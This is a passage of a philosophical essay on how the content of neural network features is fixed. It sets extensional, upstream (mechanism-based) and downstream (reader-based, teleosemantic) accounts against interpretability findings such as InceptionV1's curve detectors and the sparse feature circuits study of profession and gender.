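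All these tests measure behaviour, as Quine asked, but after the speaker herself has changed. The equivalent test for a network compares its outputs after further training or damage has altered its weights. A feature's total extension is defined for fixed weights, so it leaves out the facts Evans and Davies relied on.

Crispin Wright accepted that evidence of this kind would be significant but rejected Evans's conclusion. In *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?* (1986), he asked why the evidence should favour T2 over a version of T1 with added causal claims. One could keep T1's list of 100 sentence meanings and add that a single state of the nervous system is involved in understanding every sentence that contains *a*. This predicts the same pattern of loss without saying that the state has anything to do with John. Wright also noted that Evans gave the T2 speaker 20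 states for 21 axioms, so nothing in her corresponds to the rule of combination. Davies's test may help with this second objection, because if one correction changed how she understood all 100 sentences, that would be a reason to posit a state for the rule.

Wright's first complaint is harder to answer, and it applies directly to networks. A researcher could describe everything that *h* does on every input, add a diagram of its connections, and still decline to say that it represents red. Evans has a partial answer. In his diagrams, hearing *a* leads to the speaker's store of knowledge about John, through one link in a T2 speaker and ten in a T1 speaker. So the state for *a* connects a word with what the speaker knows about a person, which is more than what ten sentences have in common. But this answer assumes that the store is about John, and for a feature in the middle of a network we may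 have no such store.

### Mechanisms that break down

Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) raises a different objection. Kripke defined a function, *quus*, that gives the sum of two numbers if both are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. If someone has never added numbers as large as 57, all her past answers fit both plus and quus. One might hope to tell the two apart by mechanism, and say that an adding machine computes plus because it is built to add.

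Kripke replied that a real machine can break down when its gears slip or its wires melt, and then give an answer other than the sum. If the physical machine alone determined which function it computes, that answer would have to be correct for some other function. We call it a malfunction because we know what the designer intended, and a different designer might have wanted that answer. The machine is also finite, so it can't add numbers too large for it to hold.

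A neural network's weights are stored as numbers, and the arithmetic to perform on them is specified separately from any particular chip. So if a faulty chip multiplies two numbers wrongly, we can identify the fault without knowing what any feature represents. But checking the arithmetic doesn't identify the errors that matter for content, since the chip may do every multiplication correctly when *h* responds to a green ball in dim light.

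The best reply starts from the network's history. Training kept a connection from colour to *h* because it reduced the network's errors. If dim green balls activate *h* by another route, and training included no such balls, that route did not reduce errors and is a by-product, so there is a reason to count the response to the green ball as a mistake. Ruth Millikan gave Kripke a similar answer in 1990, based on the evolved purposes of animals. In her example, a male hoverfly that misses a passing female has failed to do what its inherited mechanism is for.

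In this reply, the defender concedes that a mechanism doesn't set its own standard of correctness, since the standard now comes from the history of training. The mechanism is still needed, because red and round occurred together throughout that history, and only the connections show which of them was affecting *h*. A critic can object that the connection reduced errors just as much by responding to round things, since every red thing was round. The defender then has to say that only the property that caused the response counts, not everything that came with it. Evans claimed less than this. In a passage that *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* quotes, he denied that a speaker can keep tacit knowledge while failing to apply it, as someone can with a rule they know but don't think of in time.

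### Two networks that draw the same skull

Evans's speakers are imaginary, but researchers have since compared real networks with the same outputs. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) used networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates, *x* and *y*, and its distance from the centre, *d* = √(*x*² + *y*²), and outputs the pixel's hue, saturation and brightness. Running the network on every pixel produces the picture, which is therefore a complete record of the network's behaviour on those inputs. Each hidden neuron's activations across the pixels also form a picture, so a researcher can see what every neuron contributes.

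Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, an earlier experiment in which people chose the pictures they found interesting and an evolutionary algorithm produced variations on them. The algorithm altered the weights and added neurons and connections, so later networks built on the regularities of earlier ones. Kumar and colleagues took a network that draws a skull and rewrote it in ordinary layers without changing what it computes. They then trained other networks to draw the same skull, using stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights in small steps to reduce error.

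The trained and evolved networks produced matching pictures, but their hidden neurons looked very different. In the trained networks, Kumar and colleagues found what they call *fractured entangled representation*. "Fractured" means that separate parts of a network do the same job in different contexts when one part would have been enough. "Entangled" means that parts that should be independent affect each other, as when the neurons that change a person's hair colour in an image generator also change the leaves in the background. The evolved networks had much less of this. Changing individual weights also varied the picture's underlying concepts far better in the evolved networks than in the trained ones.

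That last result resembles Evans's evidence, because the differences show up when something inside the network changes. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II (2025)* describes such networks as equivalent under observation but different under intervention. The experiment doesn't show what caused the difference, since the evolved networks had no fixed target and also grew from simpler ones. Kumar and colleagues don't claim that gradient descent must always produce fracture, and they hypothesize that the result extends to large language models.

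The skull networks are good evidence that networks with the same outputs can differ internally, but weaker evidence that content depends on mechanism. Only their final outputs are equal. Their hidden neurons are active on different pixels, so those neurons already have different contents on an extensional account. To test the mechanism view, we need two features that are active on exactly the same inputs and differ only in how the network computes or uses them.

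### Evidence of content, or part of what determines it

Someone who appeals to mechanism has to decide whether the two features in such a pair have the same content. One option is to say that they do, and that mechanism only gives us better evidence of a feature's total extension, which is how Carnap used the blueprint. This keeps the total-extension account of content, along with its problems with error and with properties that coincide on every possible input.

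The two features could instead differ in content. Suppose both are active on all red objects and on green balls in dim light. One is active on the green balls because an upstream part that measures colour misclassifies dim green as red. The other has a separate part that detects dim green balls. The first feature seems to represent red and is sometimes wrong, while the second seems to represent "red object or green ball in dim light" and is always right. A theory that accepted this difference would allow features to be wrong about their inputs, but it would also have to say which differences in mechanism affect content, because many clearly don't.

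A difference in learning isn't enough to show that two units represent different things. Take a unit that receives a number *x* and outputs *v* · max(0, *wx*), where *v* and *w* are weights. With *w* = 1 and *v* = 1, it outputs *x* whenever *x* is positive and 0 otherwise. With *w* = 2 and *v* = ½, its outputs are the same. But if we train both versions on an example with *x* = 1, a small step of gradient descent changes the output in proportion to *w*² + *v*², which is 2 for the first version and 4.25 for the second. The second learns more than twice as fast from that example, but we wouldn't conclude that it represents something else.

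Evans's tests do better here because they concern which abilities change together, not how quickly they change. But the example of memory cells that share nutrients shows that abilities can also change together for reasons unrelated to what a system represents. So anyone who makes mechanism part of content has to distinguish connections that carry information about a property, such as colour, from those that only affect how the network runs.

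## Content as what a feature is computed from

The obvious place to start is with the connections that lead into a feature. If a neuron receives signals only from the part of the network that measures colour, it seems to represent red rather than round, even if it has only ever been active on red balls.

The *upstream account* makes this idea exact. It assumes that one upstream part carries information about colour and another about shape. A feature represents red rather than round if changing the colour part with the shape part held fixed changes the feature, but changing the shape part with the colour part held fixed never does.

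Let *a* be the state of the colour part and *b* the state of the shape part, so that *h* = *g*(*a*, *b*) for some function *g* that depends on the weights. Write *a*₁ and *b*₁ for their states on a red ball, and *a*₀ and *b*₀ for their states on a green cube. Training covers only *g*(*a*₁, *b*₁) = 1 and *g*(*a*₀, *b*₀) = 0. An analyst can find the two missing values with interchange interventions. She runs the network on the red ball and replaces *a*₁ with *a*₀, which gives *g*(*a*₀, *b*₁). She then runs it on the red ball again and replaces only *b*₁ with *b*₀, which gives *g*(*a*₁, *b*₀). The states she combines come from two training pictures, so she doesn't need a picture of a red cube.

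| *g*(*a*₁, *b*₀) | *g*(*a*₀, *b*₁) | Does colour make a difference? | Does shape make a difference? | Verdict on *h* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | yes | no | red rather than round |
| 0 | 1 | no | yes | round rather than red |
| 0 | 0 | yes | yes | depends on both |
| 1 | 1 | yes | yes | depends on both |

If *a* and *b* respond correctly to every object, then *g*(*a*₁, *b*₀) is also the value *h* would take on a red cube, and the upstream account gives the same answer as the total-extension account. The two accounts can differ if the colour part responds wrongly to some objects, such as green balls in dim light. They can also differ about properties that coincide on every possible input. For example, no picture can show a triangle with equal sides and unequal angles, but an analyst can change the value of the part that compares sides without changing the part that compares angles.

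### Reading a curve detector from its weights

A 2020 series of articles in the online journal *Distill* made influential early use of this kind of evidence to study InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. One of the articles, *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), gave seven arguments that a family of the classifier's neurons detects curves, with each neuron preferring a different orientation. Four of the arguments concern the images that activate the neurons, such as photographs, drawn curves and images optimised by computer to activate a neuron strongly. The other three concern the neurons' connections: what feeds into them, how later neurons use their output, and whether someone who claims to understand the mechanism can rebuild it by hand.

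The curve neurons receive most of their input from simpler curve and line detectors. The weights between an early curve detector and a later one form a 5 by 5 grid, with one weight for each relative position. If the two neurons prefer similar orientations, the large positive weights lie along an arc, and the weights around the arc are zero or slightly negative. If they prefer opposite orientations, the weights along the arc are negative. The later neuron is therefore most active when small pieces of curve with roughly the right orientations line up along a larger curve. Olah and colleagues could infer this from the weights without showing the network any pictures.

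Curves also coincided with other things in the photographs. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, found that many of the images that most strongly activated one neuron were of clocks, so someone might have called it a clock detector. To find out what in a photograph activated the neuron, they multiplied the activation of each neuron in the previous layer by its weight into the curve neuron, and generated an image from the results. These images showed the curves in the photographs. The extensional evidence would have been enough here, because simple drawings of curves, without clocks, raised the neurons' activations to as much as 24 standard deviations above average.

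In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues set the weights of a small network by hand, using the mechanism they had found in InceptionV1. The handmade neurons responded to drawn curves much as InceptionV1's did, across a range of sizes and orientations. So the mechanism is enough to produce roughly the right activations, but this comparison can't prove that InceptionV1 uses it, since different mechanisms can produce the same outputs. InceptionV1's own weights are better evidence that it does. Even so, Olah and colleagues acknowledged that they didn't understand the role of many smaller weights, and that the neurons might occasionally respond to something other than curves.

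Cammarata and colleagues expected to spend a week on the curve neurons but spent months. Software now does much of the tracing, mostly in language models. *Circuit Tracing* describes a method that replaces some of a model's layers with a *transcoder*, a second network that imitates those layers using features that are easier to interpret. The method produces an *attribution graph*, which shows how features contributed to each other and to the output on a single prompt. The open-source tool *circuit-tracer* calculates these contributions from the input tokens onwards and lets a user set any feature to a new value to see whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

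This comes close to automating the upstream test, but the graph describes the replacement rather than the original layers. The difference may not matter for predicting outputs, but it matters more if a feature's content depends on how the original network computes it. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) proposes avoiding this problem by training models in which most weights are zero, so that researchers can study the model's own connections. Barez and colleagues warn that the field tends to reward persuasive explanations over faithful ones, and they recommend checking any proposed circuit by removing it and comparing the damage with that from removing random parts of the same size.

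### A classifier that could use profession or gender

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, tested whether tracing a classifier's inputs can separate two properties that coincide perfectly in its training data. From a set of professional biographies, they kept only those of male professors and female nurses. They then trained a simple classifier to distinguish professors from nurses using the internal activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model. The classifier could therefore do equally well by learning profession, gender or a mixture of the two.

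To find out which it had learned, they divided the model's activations into features with sparse autoencoders and estimated how much each feature affected the classifier. If *m* measures the classifier's error on a biography *x*, the effect of a feature is

*m*(*x*, with the feature set to 0) − *m*(*x*).

Calculating this separately for every feature would take too long, so they approximated it from gradients, which measure how quickly *m* changes as each activation changes. This left 67 features with substantial effects.

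Marks and colleagues then looked at the texts that most strongly activated each of the 67 features, and at the words whose probability changed most when they removed the feature from the model. One feature was active on words associated with women in biographies of women, and made the words "husband" and "née" more likely. Another was active on "RN" and "nurse". They judged 55 features irrelevant to profession and set them to zero. They then tested the classifier on a balanced set, with equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses.

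| Classifier | Answers that match profession | Answers that match gender | Male nurses and female professors classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.5% |
| After removing 55 features | 88.5% | 54.0% | 84.5% |
| After removing them and retraining on the original biographies | 93.1% | 52.0% | 91.1% |
| Trained on balanced biographies | 93.0% | 49.4% | 93.6% |

The last column can be calculated from the other two. Profession and gender correspond to the same answer on half of the balanced set and to opposite answers on the other half. If *p*% of all answers match profession and *q*% match gender, the classifier is right about profession on (*p* − *q* + 50)% of the half where the two differ. On that half, the original classifier's answer matched gender about three times out of four. After the researchers removed the 55 features, it usually matched profession.

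They achieved this without any labelled biographies of male nurses or female professors. Their judgements worked as well as using the labels of the balanced set to choose which 55 features to remove, which also gave a profession accuracy of 88.5%. When they removed 55 neurons instead of 55 autoencoder features, again using the balanced labels to choose them, only 75.5% of answers matched profession and 73.2% still matched gender.

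Later work suggests that the result doesn't depend on one model or one set of features. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) reports a further 1.7% gain in profession accuracy from more specialised autoencoders, which captured some of what the general ones had missed. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) describes a faster way to find the relevant features. On three language models, this method matched or slightly exceeded the earlier method's profession accuracy and kept gender accuracy near 50%.

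The experiment is still an easier case than that of the red and round objects. Profession and gender coincided in the classifier's training data, but they often did not in the wide variety of text used to train the language model. Marks and colleagues left the language model's weights unchanged and trained their autoencoders on varied text too. Separate features for profession and gender were therefore available before the classifier was trained on any biographies. If the language model had been trained only on text about male professors and female nurses, it might never have developed those separate features.

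The upstream account also doesn't imply that the original classifier's output represented gender, even though the classifier mostly followed gender. The profession features affected the output as well, since the classifier could still tell nurses from professors after the researchers had removed the gender features. Because both properties made a difference, the account doesn't single out either one as what the output represented.

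### What makes an upstream part a colour part

The criterion assumes that the analyst already knows which part carries colour and which carries shape. On the training pictures, the colour part and the shape part both take one state on red balls and another on everything else, as *h* does. If we can doubt whether *h* represents red, we can raise the same doubt about *a*.

Researchers usually decide what the upstream parts represent by looking at what activates them. Marks and colleagues identified the gender features this way, although they also looked at the features' effects on the model's predictions. When they asked other people to label features, they noticed that the labellers often chose a topic, such as politics, and overlooked grammar, such as the activating words all being plural nouns. The curve work also depends on labels for earlier neurons, because an arc of positive weights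 detects curves only if those neurons respond to small pieces of curve.

We could apply the upstream criterion again and ask what the network computes *a* from, but this raises the same question about the parts one layer further back. Eventually we reach the pixels of a picture or the tokens of a text, which have nothing upstream of them in the network. All we then know about *h* is the complete rule that maps each input to an activation, and this rule also determines the total extension. So the upstream account seems to need the extensional account at every step, and to become the same account when it reaches the inputs.

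A defender can reply that the regress ends at the inputs, which have agreed meanings. A number in the red channel of an image stands for the amount of red light at one point because the designers of the image format chose that convention, and a token stands for a particular string of characters for the same sort of reason. Neither convention depends on what activates any part of the network.

The analyst can work forwards from the pixels. Suppose *a* is the average of the red grid minus the average of the green grid. Shuffling the pixels would destroy the shapes in the picture but leave both averages unchanged, so *a* can't carry information about how the pixels are arranged. Now suppose the network computes *b* from the sum of the three colour values at each pixel. Repainting a red ball in a shade of green with the same sum would leave *b* unchanged, so *b* can't distinguish the two colours.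 The analyst can establish both facts by arithmetic, without finding a green ball or relying on a label based on the pictures that activate the feature.

This reply answers part of the objection. Reaching the pixels doesn't oblige the analyst to forget everything between them and *h*. She has the rule for *h*, the rule for each part on the way and the connections between the parts, and two networks can share the first and differ in the rest. So if one network compares a triangle's sides and another compares its angles, the upstream account can distinguish *equilateral* from *equiangular*, which the total-extension account could not. (Whether the distinction belongs to the feature's content, or only to our evidence about it, depends on the choice that anyone who appeals to mechanism has to make.)

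The reply has more trouble accounting for mistakes. Suppose *h* is active on a dim green ball because *a* is in its usual state for red objects. We would like to say that *h* has inherited a mistake from the colour part, but this requires some standard other than the connections, such as the history of training. The rule for *a*, worked out from the pixels, gives this state to both red objects and dim green ones, so it fits "carries *red*, and is sometimes wrong" no better than "carries *red or dim green*, and is always right".

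Researchers who study neurons in real networks rely on such a standard, usually without stating it. When Cammarata and colleagues sorted images by hand and weighted each activation by its size and frequency, curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of one neuron's activity. They attributed the rest to labelling errors and noisy images that made the neuron "misfire". They may well be right, but calling an activation a misfire assumes that the neuron represents curves.

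The agreed meanings of pixels also cover only light, while many feature labels refer to objects. Another neuron in InceptionV1 appears to respond to upward-facing curves and, puzzlingly, to curves at two other angles. The photographs that activate it show the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle, so Cammarata and colleagues preferred to call it a detector of tilted circles in three dimensions. They described this as a judgement call. An analyst who knew every weight between the pixels and this neuron would still have to decide whether it represents curves or the rims of cups.

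### A unit that reads both properties

Even if we grant that the labels on the upstream parts are correct, a feature may use both parts unequally. Take a unit that is active when

0.7*c* + 0.3*s* > 0.5,

where *c* = 1 for red objects and *s* = 1 for round ones.

| Object | 0.7*c* + 0.3*s* | Active? |
|---|---|---|
| Green cube | 0 | no |
| Green ball | 0.3 | no |
| Red cube | 0.7 | yes |
| Red ball | 1.0 | yes |

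The unit is active on exactly the red objects, so on the total-extension account it represents red. The upstream criterion gives the same result if *c* and *s* can only be 0 or 1. Changing *s* then moves the total from 0 to 0.3, or from 0.7 to 1, and neither change crosses the cutoff, so the connection from shape never affects whether the unit is active.

The parts of a real network usually take intermediate values. Suppose poor lighting lowers the colour part's output on a red object from 1 to 0.6. If the object is a cube, the total is 0.42 and the unit is inactive. If it is a ball, the total is 0.72 and the unit is active. Shape determines whether the unit is active whenever *c* is between about 0.29 and 0.71. In that range both properties make a difference, so the criterion no longer implies that the unit represents red rather than round.

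Whether "red" is the right description of the unit therefore depends on which values the analyst may give to the upstream parts. She could use only the values they took in training, but the upstream account was meant to use facts about the network beyond its behaviour in training. If she allows intermediate values, "red" is a poor description of what the network computes the unit from, although it still summarises well what the unit does with clear examples.

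One could say instead that the unit represents red to degree 0.7. The advantage of degrees is clearest when the two weights are almost equal. With weights of 0.51 for colour and 0.49 for shape, the unit is active on exactly the red objects. With the weights the other way round, it is active on exactly the round ones. On the total-extension account, this tiny change to the wiring replaces one content with another, whereas on a graded account it hardly matters. But a graded account no longer tells us what the unit represents, only how much each property contributes. (A later part that read the total itself, and not just whether it exceeded 0.5, would receive both contributions.)

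Another response is to deny that the unit is a proper feature. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, define features as units of representation that can't be broken down into simpler independent factors. If a network has separate parts for colour and shape, a weighted sum of the two fails this definition. But they also mention a data-based definition, which counts a feature as reducible if it separates into statistically independent patterns in the inputs. Red and round aren't independent in the training data, since each guarantees the other, so the unit would be irreducible on the training pictures but reducible on pictures in which colour and shape vary independently.

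Simple training tends to produce mixed units. Suppose the unit's total is *w*₁*c* + *w*₂*s*, and training adjusts *w*₁ and *w*₂ by gradient descent. Each weight changes in proportion to an error signal multiplied by that weight's input. Since *c* = *s* on every training picture, the two weights always receive the same adjustment, and the difference *w*₁ − *w*₂ keeps its starting value. If the weights end up at 0.7 and 0.3, training has made their sum large enough to be useful, but the gap of 0.4 in favour of colour comes entirely from their random starting values.

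A defender of mechanism also can't appeal to the network's history to favour colour in this case, because training strengthened the connections from colour and shape by the same amount and for the same reason, which is that each reduced errors. This result depends on the two signals having equal strength. If the colour part's values were twice as large as the shape part's, the weight on colour would grow twice as fast, and training would favour colour.

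In a large network, the strict criterion may hardly ever settle what a feature represents, because almost every part has some slight influence on the feature. The curve neurons, for example, had many small unexplained weights. In a separate experiment on grammar, Marks and colleagues identified a circuit of 86 parts, few enough for people to label, but it accounted for only about a fifth of the model's performance. A workable version of the upstream account would need a cutoff below which effects are ignored. Ignoring a few stray weights might be easy to defend, but it would be hard to justify ignoring the 0.3 in our example, since that connection determines what happens to a badly lit red ball.

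### Properties merged at the first step

In other networks, there may be no separate colour and shape parts to test. Before drawing that conclusion, an analyst should check whether they exist in a form she hasn't looked for. Suppose two neurons compute

*n*₁ = *c* + *s* and *n*₂ = *c* − *s*.

Each neuron depends on both colour and shape, so neither carries colour alone. But half the sum of the neurons' activations is the colour, *c*, and half their difference is the shape, *s*. She can change colour alone by raising or lowering both neurons by the same amount, and shape alone by moving them by equal amounts in opposite directions. Colour and shape are therefore carried by separate directions in activation space rather than by separate neurons.

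These directions would be hard to find from the training pictures. Since *c* = *s* on all of them, *n*₂ is always 0 and only *n*₁ varies. Nothing in those activations would lead a sparse autoencoder trained on them alone to find more than one feature. Marks and colleagues' autoencoders could separate gender from profession because they were trained on more varied text. The poor results with neurons suggest that the two properties were easier to separate as directions.

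An analyst's choice of parts can also split up a single structure. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) revisits the curve neurons of InceptionV1 and argues that individual neurons and ordinary autoencoder features each capture only fragments of one structure, which represents a curve's orientation. A feature with several dimensions stayed active on curves of every orientation and encoded the orientation in its internal geometry. The choice of parts therefore determines whether each orientation has its own part or all of them share one.

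Sometimes the network itself merges colour and shape, and no choice of parts will separate them. Suppose the network's first step computes *m* = *c* + *s* and everything later depends only on *m*. A red cube and a green ball both give *m* = 1, so every later feature must respond to them in the same way, and none can be active on exactly the red objects or exactly the round ones. The network has discarded the difference between colour and shape, so an analyst should conclude that these features represent neither red nor round.

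The case is harder if the first step computes *m* = 0.7*c* + 0.3*s*. The four kinds of object give four different values, and a later unit with a cutoff of 0.5 is active on exactly the red ones. That unit has the same total extension as the mixed unit with separate inputs, but the network has no separate internal parts for colour and shape.

Something similar can happen in an image network if a first-layer neuron has large weights on the red grid, arranged in an arc, so that it responds to red curved edges. Only the pixels are upstream of it. These pixels carry both colour, in the relation between the three grids, and shape, in the arrangement across the picture. To change the colour and keep the shape, the analyst has to repaint the ball green, creating the input that was missing from the training set. The upstream test then becomes a test of the total extension and no longer has the advantage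 of not needing new inputs.

On the upstream account, there may be no fact about whether such a feature represents red rather than round. "Red and round" doesn't fit either, since the unit with the 0.5 cutoff is active on a red cube. A defender of the account can accept that there is no such fact, on the grounds that a network that never separates two properties doesn't represent one rather than the other. But then the unit doesn't represent red, even though it is active on every red object and on nothing else. Someone who finds that too strict can object that any later part of the network that depends only on whether the unit is active would respond the same way if the unit's input had come from colour alone.

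## Content as what later parts of the network use a feature for

Later parts of a network receive a feature's activation but not information about how the network computed it. Any part that takes a feature as input is a *reader* of that feature. On the *downstream account*, a feature represents the condition under which its readers' use of it succeeds. Suppose a network controls a sorting machine, and a reader of the feature *h* opens the chute to a bin for red plastic whenever *h* is active. Opening the chute succeeds if the object is red, whatever its shape, so *h* represents red.

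This account allows for mistakes. If *h* is active on a green ball in dim light, the ball lands in the wrong bin, and we can say that *h* misrepresented it as red. The account can also assign content to a feature in a network that mixes colour and shape at the first step, since it doesn't need separate upstream parts. But it depends on what "succeeds" means. The machine's owner decided what the bin was for, whereas usually nobody has decided what a feature in the middle of a network is for. Philosophers who study animal minds have a similar problem, and many have looked to natural selection for a standard of success.

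### The frog and the lead pellet

A frog darts out its tongue at anything small, dark and moving, even a lead pellet. Such things are often nutritious, so the habit feeds the frog. Some internal state connects the frog's eyes to its tongue, and philosophers disagree about what that state represents.

Ruth Millikan's theory, first set out in 1984, implies that the frog's visual signal represents frog food. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004, revised 2022) explains that she treats every representation as a message from a *producer* to one or more *consumers*. In the frog, the producer is the visual system, and the consumer is the motor mechanisms that catch prey. Consumers correspond to readers in the downstream account.

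To find a representation's content, we look at the past occasions on which ancestral consumers did whatever led natural selection to preserve them, and ask what the representation had to correspond to on those occasions for this to work. Prey-catching mechanisms survived because they fed frogs, and they fed frogs only when there was food where the tongue landed. The correspondence doesn't have to be reliable. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, nearby beavers dive for cover. The splash can represent danger even if there are many false alarms, because danger explains why diving was useful when it was.

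Karen Neander argued in an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* that the frog's state represents something small, dark and moving. Her reason was that a normal frog's visual system isn't causally sensitive to nutrition, and natural selection can't have favoured a sensitivity that no frog had. It favoured a sensitivity to small, dark, moving things. Their being nutritious explains why this sensitivity was useful, but on her view it isn't part of the content.

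Both theories allow the frog to make mistakes, but they disagree about which of its responses are mistakes.

| What the frog snaps at | Millikan: *frog food* | Neander: *small, dark, moving thing* |
|---|---|---|
| A fly | correct | correct |
| A moving lead pellet | mistake | correct |
| An experimenter's hand, after damage to the frog's thalamus | mistake | mistake |

Neander argued that the contents her theory assigns fit the science of vision better. Mainstream theories hold that the brain represents an object's visible surface before it represents anything invisible, such as nutritional value. Millikan asked how, in that case, a tortoise could ever think "chow this way". She separates the property that causes a representation from the property it represents.

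A story by the philosopher Paul Pietroski is closer to the case of the red and round objects, because two properties coincide in it. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state caused by red things. These kimu enjoy the state, so they climb a hill every morning to see something red. Their predators, the snorf, hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only because it keeps the kimu out of the valley. Millikan accepts that on her theory the state represents that there are fewer snorf in that direction. Pietroski objects that if someone planted a red flag among the snorf, the kimu would eagerly go to it. Taking the state to represent red predicts what the kimu will do, although the smaller number of snorf uphill explains why they have the state.

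Millikan's consumer-based theory also gives the producer a role in fixing content. Critics have said that on her theory the content of the frog's signal must be *uninfected food with no crow nearby*, because catching a fly would do the frog no good if the fly were infected or a crow were standing nearby. She replied that the frog's visual system would then have to pick up signals carrying all that information, and there are none. This reply appeals to the visual system, which is the producer, and Millikan rejects the reading of her theory on which only consumers matter. Neander doubted that consumers alone could determine content, because we can truly describe the frog's motor system either as turning it towards food or as turning it towards small, dark, moving things.

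### Two readers of one feature

The frog's state has one main consumer, but a feature in a network can have many readers, and they may use it differently. Take a feature with the activation

*r* = max(0, 0.7*c* + 0.3*s* − 0.5).

It uses the same weighted sum as the mixed unit with a cutoff of 0.5, but its readers also receive the amount by which the sum exceeds the cutoff. Reader A switches on when *r* is above 0.1, and reader B when *r* is above 0.3.

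| Object | *r* | Reader A | Reader B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green cube | 0 | off | off |
| Green ball | 0 | off | off |
| Red cube | 0.2 | on | off |
| Red ball | 0.5 | on | on |

The readers always switch on together on the training pictures, which show only green cubes and red balls. Suppose A adds one to a count of red objects and B adds one to a count of red balls. Both counts would be right for all four kinds of object, so both readers succeed, but *r* has to carry different information for each of them.

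One could say that *r* has two contents, *red* and *red and round*. This sounds contradictory when the input is a red cube, because only *red* is true of it. The contradiction disappears if 0.2 counts as a "yes" for A and a "no" for B. But then *r* represents red for A and red and round for B, which makes its content relative to the part of the network that reads it.

Relative content fits Millikan's picture of a message with several consumers, but it has odd consequences. Suppose the network at first has only reader A, and further training adds reader B without changing anything upstream. The feature's activation on every input stays the same, yet the feature gains a content relative to B. In a large network with thousands of readers, the question "What does this feature represent?" would have no answer unless it specified a reader.

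Another option is to call the content indeterminate. The philosopher David Papineau accepts this for animals that lack separate beliefs and desires, and Daniel Dennett thinks such indeterminacy does no harm. But "indeterminate" seems a poor description of *r*, because each reader uses *r* in a definite way.

A better answer may be that each value of *r* has its own content. Honeybees dance to direct other bees to nectar, and on Millikan's theory the length and direction of part of the dance correspond to the distance and direction of the nectar. Similarly, 0 could mean *not red*, 0.2 *red but not round*, and 0.5 *red and round*. But neither reader needs the whole code, since A responds the same way to 0.2 and 0.5, and B responds the same way to 0 and 0.2. Also, *r* never took the value 0.2 in training, so no past successes could give that value a meaning.

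On each of these answers, a device can extract information from *r* without counting as a reader. Researchers often train a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts some property from a network's activations. A probe with a cutoff of 0.3 could pick out red balls even if reader A were the only reader in the network. Williams and colleagues report an argument by the philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann that a state carrying information counts as a belief only if the system itself uses it. If the same holds for features, the probe shows that *r* carries information about shape, but doesn't make shape part of what *r* represents.

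### Success on the training data

We know when readers A and B succeed only because we specified in the example what they were counting. In ordinary training, the nearest thing to success is a low error, which means that the network's output is close to the training label. Suppose the label is 1 for red balls and 0 for green cubes. A reader that pushes the output towards 1 when *h* is active reduces the error on every red ball. We could explain its success equally well by saying that the objects were red or that they were round.

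The two explanations agree on every success and failure, since *c* = *s* on every training input. "Red and round" and "red or round or both" also fit. So if success means success in training, the downstream account leaves open the same four rules as the training-extension account.

Intervening on the feature doesn't remove the ambiguity. An analyst can switch *h* on when the input is a green cube and see the output change from 0 to 1. This shows that *h* affects the output, and in which direction, but not whether *h* represents red or round, because 1 was the right answer for both red things and round things.

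Removing information from the network has a similar weakness. In iterative null space projection, a researcher trains a classifier to predict a property from the activations, removes the direction the classifier relied on, and repeats this until no such classifier can predict the property. If the network then does worse at its task, it seems to have been using that property. According to Williams and colleagues, the philosopher Jacqueline Harding argues that this method fails to distinguish the content a researcher has in mind from a confounding one. In the example of the red balls and green cubes, any direction that predicts red also predicts round, so removing the information about colour also removes the information about shape.

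The connections between a feature's readers and other features can provide further evidence of what the feature represents. Suppose the network also sorts green and blue objects of various shapes, none of them round, and that activity in any one of *h*, the green feature and the blue feature cancels the effect of the other two on the readers of *h*. This would suggest that *h* stands for a colour. But this inference relies on the labels "green" and "blue", which lead to the same regress as the labels on upstream parts.

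### What caused the labels

Jerry Fodor argued that natural selection can't separate coinciding properties either. If the flies in a frog's habitat are all small, dark and moving, and nothing else there is, then snapping at flies is as useful as snapping at small, dark, moving things. The standard reply is that selection *for* a property depends on what the property causes. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped animals survive, so natural selection favoured hearts for pumping.

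We can ask the same causal question about training labels. Suppose the person who labelled the pictures looked only at colour. She never saw a green ball, but if she had, she would have labelled it 0. The objects' colour caused their labels, and their shape was only correlated with their colour. This is a reason to say that the network succeeds when its output matches the colour, even though the training data alone don't establish this.

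However, the causes of the labels don't determine how the network computes *h*. With the same labels, one network might compute it from colour and another from shape. Neander noted that the causal reply doesn't decide the case of the frog, since both properties helped when the insect's appearance triggered the tongue and its nutrients fed the frog. Applied to networks, the two theories disagree whenever the labeller and the network relied on different properties.

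| | Labeller went by colour | Labeller went by shape |
|---|---|---|
| Network computes *h* from colour | *red* on both theories | Neander: *red*; Millikan: *round* |
| Network computes *h* from shape | Neander: *round*; Millikan: *red* | *round* on both theories |

A network in the bottom left cell is like the frog. It responds to shape, which worked in training because all the round things were red. If we say that *h* represents red, then its activation on a green ball is a mistake, and a developer who wanted a red detector would see it that way. Saying that *h* represents round lets us predict that it will be active on the ball. I would not expect one label both to identify mistakes and to predict activation.

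The training algorithm receives only pictures and numbers, not the labeller's reasons, so someone who labelled by shape would have produced the same file, and the same random seed would have led to the same weights. On Millikan's theory, the two networks could still differ in content, although they would respond identically to every red cube.

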